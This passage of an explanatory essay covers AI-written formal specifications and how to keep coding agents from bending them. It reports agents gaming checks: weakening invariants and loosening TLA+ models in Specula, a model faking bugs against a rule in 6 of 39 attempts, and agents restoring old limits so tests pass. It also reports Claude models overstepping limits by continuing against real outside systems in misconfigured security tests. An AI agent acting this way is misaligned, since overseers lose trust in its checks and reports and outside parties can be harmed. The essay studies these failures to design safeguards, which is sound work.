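| Surface | Question | Example of a failure |
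|---|---|---|
| A | Does the verifier accept the program? | A proof step is missing |
| B | Does the program's postcondition refer to the separate specification? | There is no postcondition at all |
| C | Does the specification capture what the user asked for? | A program for finding the largest number must only return something that isn't negative |

On the list [5, 3, 7], a program that returns 0 would pass A and B in the last example.

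The team got the 99.1% by rebuilding a system, published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025, that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. The team ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 attempts. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the result was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. On two harder sets of Python problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the attempts, and the share with such a postcondition was 2.7% and 2.3%.

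Vempaty and colleagues think Claude probably left out postconditions because it followed an example in the original system's instructions that had none, so these results don't show that it was unable to write them. Most of the programs were correct, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's tests, but the proofs contributed very little to that.

The 1.9% figure also calls for caution, because the team's check for surface B looks only for a name. It rejects a good postcondition, such as "the result equals 2x", if it is written directly in the program. It also accepts a named rule that is always true. The share of accepted programs with any postcondition is more informative. It was only 5.3%, so at most 5.3% of the accepted programs had a proof about their results.

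The team studied surface C with VCG, its own system at Emergence AI, which rejects any component that fails the check for surface B. Emergence AI reports in *VCG* that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed this check in an early audit. For the main experiment, VCG wrote Rust programs for two sets of problems. In one set, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and in the other, 229 of 1,545 did. Some of these failures may come from translation errors or faulty tests rather than from the specifications.

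Vempaty and colleagues then examined the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests. They ran each program's postcondition on right and wrong answers, much as Agarwal and colleagues do, and also checked the preconditions. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. A correct program can thus easily have a specification that a wrong program would also satisfy.

Writing specifications may even make the programs worse. Emergence AI reports that on three sets of tests, VCG's Python programs passed 14 to 16 percentage points less often than programs from the same model without any verification. It attributes this to specifications that drift from the requirements, because VCG then tries to satisfy the wrong specification. It adds that the plain model had probably seen some of the problems in training.

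### Finding bugs and settling correctness

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells such work, distinguish using AI-written proofs to find bugs from using them to settle whether a program is correct. The second use depends more on the specification. If an attempted proof leads an agent to a suspicious case, a programmer can run the real program on that case. If the program fails, the bug is real, even if the specification was poor. A finished proof has no such independent check, so it is only as good as its definitions and the statement it proves.

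Whoever specifies a queue shared by several threads has to decide whether to prove that items leave in the order they arrived, that no thread can block the others, or only that the program never misuses memory. They must also decide whether to assume that memory can run out. Proving one property does not establish the others.

The best evidence Tolmach and Klaus offer comes from other people's research. One team asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the research paper behind etcd's method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across several leading models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

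Where the code and the model are separate, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the model by fixed rules instead of asking an AI to interpret it. Running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results takes less work. Both methods help ensure that the model matches the code, but neither helps if the property being checked is the wrong one.

### Every test needs its own source of truth

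Each of these tests compares the specification with something that somebody has to supply and trust. Known answers have to be right, mutants have to be made from a correct program, and the description a reviewer works from has to include everything important. A new product usually lacks the years of tested answers that come with contest problems.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied several tests to thousands of AI-written Verus programs for 762 tasks. Of the programs that Verus accepted, 42.3% passed every test without a warning. Checks on known inputs and outputs rejected 23.6%. Of the programs that passed these checks, only 63.2% had specifications that Verus could prove equivalent to the benchmark's own. Some of the other proofs may have failed because the prover was too weak, and even expert-written reference specifications can be wrong.

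In one example, a program should return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so it accepted [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

Wang and colleagues also examined 61 of the benchmark's specifications that seemed suspicious and judged 36 of them probably faulty. When they added a missing guarantee to one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

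The bank's `Transfer` specification would do well on all these tests. It accepts correct transfers, rejects both wrong transfers and a program that does nothing, and allows exactly one result for any balances, accounts and amount. But no test of a single call would reveal that it lets the bank pay a retried request twice.

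## Keeping the specification fixed while the agent works

Suppose the bank adds the missing rule to its specification, allowing at most one transfer for each payment identifier. This protects customers only if the rule and its checks are still in place when the agent finishes. A coding agent often has write access to the whole project, including the specification and the tests. When a check fails, the agent can make it pass either by repairing the program or by changing the check's requirements.

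### Weakened invariants and edited tests

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in formal models. In the Specula system, AI agents write TLA+ models and invariants for existing programs, such as MongoDB and etcd, and a model checker uses them to look for bugs. A model is useful only if it behaves like the real program, so Specula records what the program does and checks that the model allows every recorded step, which is called trace validation. If a step doesn't fit, the agent has to repair the model.

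The easiest way to make a model fit the recordings is to make it allow more. In a system whose machines elect a leader, a model that let any machine vote for any candidate would fit every recorded election, but it would no longer describe the voting rules. Cheng and colleagues found that agents tend to loosen models this way. They warn that agents may also weaken invariants to match the recordings, and such changes are often hard to notice.

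Trace validation rejects a model that allows too little, so they added model checking against the invariants to reject one that allows too much. In a model of the storage system Kudu, an agent's repair fitted the recordings but let a delayed message delete a committed log entry. The model checker exposed the mistake because the invariant required all machines to agree on their committed entries.

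This works only if the agent can't simply weaken the invariant. Specula therefore requires concrete evidence for each invariant, such as code, comments, bug reports or project history, and strong evidence for any revision. When a model violates an invariant, the agent has to consider whether the model is wrong, the program has a bug or the invariant is wrong.

The third explanation was common. Agents revised invariants for 36 of the 48 systems the team ran Specula on. One invariant, that the two gateways of a network link are never both on standby, took four revisions because the model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions. Some textbook invariants are also too strong for a particular program. MongoDB can be configured to report a write as committed once most machines hold it in memory, before it reaches their disks. Specula found that change in the project's history and used a weaker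 invariant.

Evidence from the code makes sense for finding bugs in an existing program, but it is less suitable for a new one. An agent whose code pays a retried request twice could cite that code as evidence that paying twice is acceptable. The evidence should instead come from the people responsible for the requirement.

Telling an agent not to cheat may also not be enough. Specula forbids agents from faking a bug by forcing the program into an illegal state. Claude Opus 4.8 followed this rule, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it in 6 of 39 attempts to reproduce bugs that didn't exist.

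Tests are easier to change than formal invariants, but agents don't seem to rewrite them unusually often in real projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 accepted code changes in 391 Java projects. Agent-assisted changes added tests more often than human changes did, and modified or deleted existing tests less often. The odds of modifying a test were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high for agent-assisted changes. If half of the human changes modified a test, about 41% to 43% of the agent-assisted ones would.

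These results are reassuring about frequency, but they don't show whether any particular edit weakened a test. They also cover only changes that the projects accepted, and reviewers may have rejected the worst edits.

### A cart limit that changed from 30 to 90 days

A specification can also stop constraining the code even if nobody changes the tests. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, describes a shopping-cart policy he worked on with IBM's coding tool Bob. He changed a limit in the design from 30 days to 90. The code still used 30 days, but every old test passed and every requirement identifier was still linked.

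Traceability means linking requirements to the code and tests that implement them, so that a reviewer can start from a requirement and find everything that depends on it. In Eisele's example, the links were intact, but the tests had not been updated with the new number.

Suppose the policy is that a shop deletes abandoned carts after the limit:

| Age of the cart | Old rule (30 days) | New rule (90 days) | Unchanged code |
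|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | keep | keep | keep |
| 45 days | delete | keep | delete |
| 100 days | delete | delete | delete |

Tests at 20 and 100 days pass under both the old 30-day limit and the new, longer one. An old test at 45 days checks for deletion, so it passes on the unchanged code even though that code is now wrong. If an agent later corrects the code, this test will fail, and the agent may restore the 30-day limit to make it pass.

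When a change to a requirement alters the program's intended behaviour, at least one test should fail until somebody updates the code. If every test still passes, the tests probably haven't been updated to match the requirement. It would also help if each link between a requirement and a test recorded which version of the requirement the test was written for. A change to the requirement's text would then mark the link as out of date until someone had reviewed the test.

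Agents may be especially poor at noticing this problem. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark study by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, because test failures drive an agent's loop.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a proposal for linking specifications to code, calls the gradual separation of the two "silent drift". It points out that an agent that relies on an outdated specification will write code that doesn't fit the real system, so one missed update can cause further mistakes. In their study of spec-driven development, Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners mainly described comparing specifications with code when they completed a change, and seldom described doing so over time.

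Automatic checks can catch some drift. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that runs on every commit (a saved set of changes) and checks, for example, that every file belongs to a part of the specification and that anything marked as finished has test results. These checks find missing links, but the cart policy's links were all present.

*Enforcing Invariants in AI-Generated Code with ADRs and Contracts* describes a script that stops an agent from finishing if it has changed a file without opening the design decision record that governs that file. According to the post, this check shows only that the agent opened the record, and the code may still violate the decision.

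The same post recommends a tool that rewrites the specification when the code diverges from it. This is convenient when the team has deliberately changed its mind. But if the tool had found a 30-day limit in the code and a 90-day limit in the design, it could have changed the design back to 30, making the two match but erasing the owner's decision. An automatic comparison should report the difference and let a person decide which is right.

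### Who may change what

The people responsible for a program can protect its specification by limiting what each participant may change. For the bank, the permissions might be:

| Item | Who can change it | What the coding agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Two named owners, one from payments and one from engineering | Read it and propose amendments |
| Visible tests | A separate tester or testing agent | Read and run them, and dispute a result |
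| Withheld tests | The same tester | Receive a description of a failure, without the test |
| Program | The coding agent | Read and write it |

The computer should enforce these permissions, since an agent may ignore an instruction. Two owners are useful because the payments specialist knows what customers need and the engineer can see what a change would affect. But they should have a rule for settling disagreements, or the agent will have nobody to ask.

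Withholding some tests prevents the agent from fitting its program to them. But each description of a failure reveals a little about them, so after many rounds the agent may have learned much of what they cover. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs for the final evaluation out of the development loop altogether.

A proposed amendment should show everything that would change. For the cart policy, it could contain:

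- Current rule: the shop deletes an abandoned cart after 30 days.
- Proposed rule: the shop deletes an abandoned cart after 90 days.
- Reason: many customers return in their second month.
- Tests affected: change the expected result at 45 days from "delete" to "keep", and add tests at 90 and 91 days.
- Decision: approved or rejected, with the owner's name and the date.

The owner approves the specification text and the tests together, so one can't change without the other. An agent can draft both, but it shouldn't start work on a new rule until the owner has approved it.

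The agent also needs a rule for conflicting requirements. Suppose the bank requires a person to approve transfers above 10,000 and also requires every valid transfer to finish within two seconds. Nobody can review a transfer that quickly, so an agent that has to pass a speed test might remove the approval step. If the agent is allowed to stop, it can instead report the conflict and ask which requirement comes first.

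An agent should also stop or ask for help when its surroundings contradict its instructions. Krentsel and colleagues discuss three security tests in which Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. They continued as though the real systems were part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues list the lack of a requirement to stop or ask for help as a gap in the requirements, alongside the false assumption that the environment was isolated.

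Stopping can waste a lot of time if the owner is asleep and the agent has six hours of other work. In that case, Krentsel and colleagues would let it continue only with actions it can undo, such as changes in an isolated copy of the system. Sending money or deleting customer data would have to wait.

### The verification contract

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) turn the separation of roles into a complete procedure. The builder writes the program, the verifier gathers evidence about it, and a human decides what evidence is needed and whether to release the program. The builder and verifier can both be AI agents, but the verifier doesn't see the builder's conversation or reasoning, and the builder doesn't control when the verifier starts or stops.

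Before the builder begins, the human approves a verification contract, which states what somebody must demonstrate before the program is accepted. The sample contract has an entry for a service in which users may read only their own documents:

- Guarantees: the service returns no document to anyone who hasn't logged in, and no request by one user returns another user's document, even through search or export. It also rejects expired logins and never returns a deleted document.
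- Evidence: tests with many sequences of requests, tests with unusual document identifiers, and proof that the tests detect every deliberate fault in the access checks.
- Open question: may an administrator read all documents?

An agent can draft the contract, but it has to flag unanswered questions rather than answer them itself. Since the human approves the contract before any code exists, the builder can't adjust the guarantees to suit its program.

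The verifier then works in two phases:

1. In phase A, it sees the specification, the contract and the names of the functions it can call, but not the code inside them. It writes tests for each guarantee. Nobody can change these tests in the next phase.
2. In phase B, it can read the code but not edit it. It uses mutation testing to look for weaknesses in the tests, and adds tests for faults that the existing ones miss.

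Phase A prevents the verifier from copying the builder's mistakes into its tests. Phase B helps because the code may contain special cases that the specification doesn't mention.

If a test fails, the builder receives the sequence of requests, the result and the guarantee the program broke, but not the test or a suggested repair. The verifier isn't allowed to repair the program, because it would then be judging its own work. After each repair, the verifier reruns all the tests, up to a fixed number of rounds.

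The final report lists each requirement separately. In the example, the rule about documents passed, but the rule that a retried payment must not create a second transaction failed. The report gives the exact sequence that broke it, in which the first request times out, the client tries again, and the service records two payments. It also marks as untested the case where retries reach different copies of the service at the same moment. A human can then see what went wrong and what remains uncertain, which a single score would not show.

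### What the trial found

Sion and April tested the two phases, but not the contract or the report. They used three small Python services, each with ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the programs and its own tests. Verifiers working from the same specification then wrote further tests. The researchers ran each service five times and measured how many of 46 deliberate faults the tests caught.

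All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the trial couldn't show whether the arrangement stops bad programs or prevents an agent from gaming its tests. It did show that a correct program can have weak tests. In the planned analysis, the two phases together detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often.

One of these faults concerned the identifier of a retried payment. The builder had correctly tied each identifier to a user, so that logging out and back in wouldn't cause a second payment. But it never tested this, so if a later change tied the identifier to a single login, all the builder's tests would still pass.

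The trial also exposed a bug in the researchers' own test system. It ran every test without the inputs that some of them needed, so these tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version. These are the results after correction:

| Source of tests | Faults detected | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85% | 0 of 15 |
| Phase A, same model as builder | 94% | 6 of 15 |
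| Phase B, same model as builder | 95% | 6 of 15 |
| Both phases, same model as builder | 96% | 8 of 15 |
| Both phases, GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0 of 15 |

A fresh verifier caught more faults, but blocking release on any failed test would have stopped over half of the correct programs in the fourth row. Some tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded. The builder therefore needs a way to dispute a test. A builder's objection revealed the bug in the test system. The builder explained that the tests were failing because inputs were missing, and left its program unchanged.

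A verifier using another company's model did worse than one using the builder's own model, but only one pair of models was compared, so the gap may reflect a difference in the models' abilities. The verifiers also used 67,000 to 126,000 additional tokens per run, which may explain part of their advantage.

Writing tests before seeing the code was particularly useful for finding ambiguities. In the documents service, the researchers had deliberately left open whether a payment identifier could be empty. Verifiers using the builder's model raised this in most runs when they wrote the tests first (phase A). Neither the builder nor the verifier that started with the code ever raised it. No verifier asked about administrators, the example in the sample contract, so a person still has to look for questions the verifiers miss.

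### Revising the specification after release

A specification that only its owners can change may still be wrong. Krentsel and colleagues propose an outer loop around the agent's usual cycle of coding and testing, which changes only the program. If evidence from testing or use casts doubt on the program, the team takes five steps:

1. Preserve what is needed to reproduce the problem.
2. Decide whether the program, a requirement, an assumption, the evaluator or a safeguard has to change.
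3. Make that change.
4. Run the coding and testing cycle again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on who receives it and a tested way to go back.

The second step matters most, because the same complaint can have different causes. Suppose a customer reports that the bank has paid a retried request twice:

| What the team finds | What has to change |
|---|---|
| The specification forbids the second payment, but the code makes it and no test covers the case | The code, with a new test |
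| The specification has no rule about retries | The requirement, followed by the tests and the code |
| The bank assumed that phones reuse the identifier when they retry, but a new version of the app creates another one | The assumption, and probably the app or the bank's code |
| A faulty test demanded the second payment | The test, followed by the code |

An agent that sees only the complaint might add a special case to the code each time. In the second row, that would leave the requirement missing, and the next agent to rewrite the function could bring the problem back. In the third row, it would leave in place a false assumption that other parts of the bank may also rely on. A production monitor that looked for retries with new identifiers could have exposed that assumption before a customer lost money.

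Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording each thing the team learns as a rule, along with its owner, supporting evidence, scope and a reason to review it. For example, a team that doubled a waiting time because an outside service was slow should remove that rule once the service becomes faster. Otherwise such rules accumulate and begin to contradict one another, as the hand-written rules in older expert systems did. Agents could make this worse by proposing new rules faster than people can check them.

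Eisele argues in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* that teams should keep much less written specification, because permanent documents become a second system that nobody keeps up to date. He recommends writing a short brief for each change and discarding most of it after release. He would move lasting rules into tests, database constraints and access policies, because teams notice a failed check but can easily overlook an outdated paragraph. He would keep short written records for business decisions that have no other suitable place.

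This would reduce drift, but the written decision still matters. If the only record of the cart policy were a test for deletion at 45 days, nobody could tell whether the 30-day limit was a legal duty, a business choice or a guess by an earlier agent. Eisele accepts that agents can't work out such policies from code. A sentence giving the reason and the owner's name, stored beside the test, would take little effort to maintain.

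Specula's results are a good argument against freezing a specification permanently. If the agents had been unable to revise their invariants, they would have kept mistaken ones for 36 of 48 systems, and might have changed correct models to fit them. The agents had inferred these first drafts from existing projects, so people who write requirements for their own program may make fewer mistakes. They will still make some, and a strict approval process slows each correction.

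A reasonable compromise is to fix the specification during each run and let its owners amend it between runs. The agent then has a stable target, and the owners can learn from the results. Amendments should need more approval when a mistake could cause more harm, as Eisele and Krentsel and colleagues all recommend. An amendment to the cart limit would probably need only one owner's approval and a changed test. An amendment to the rule against paying twice should also need a second owner's approval and tests from someone who didn't write the code.
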